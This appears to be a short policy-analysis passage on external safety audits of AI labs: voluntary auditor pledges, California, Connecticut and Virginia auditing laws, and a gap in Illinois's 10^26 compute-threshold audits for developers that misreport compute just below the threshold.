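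The companies have agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of this kind and would benefit if they were required.

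California passed two bills on AI auditing in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as creating a state-recognized auditing framework that includes independent verification organizations, and notes that Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws. The verification organizations could check a compute total if a law or regulator required it, but WilmerHale describes no such requirement.

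Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but only for developers covered by its 10^26 threshold. A developer that wrongly puts its largest model at 9 × 10^25 would not be audited, so no auditor would find the mistake. To catch it, a state would have to require reports from developers somewhat below the threshold, or at least spot-check them. Cloud bills and chip inventories would be enough to identify these developers.
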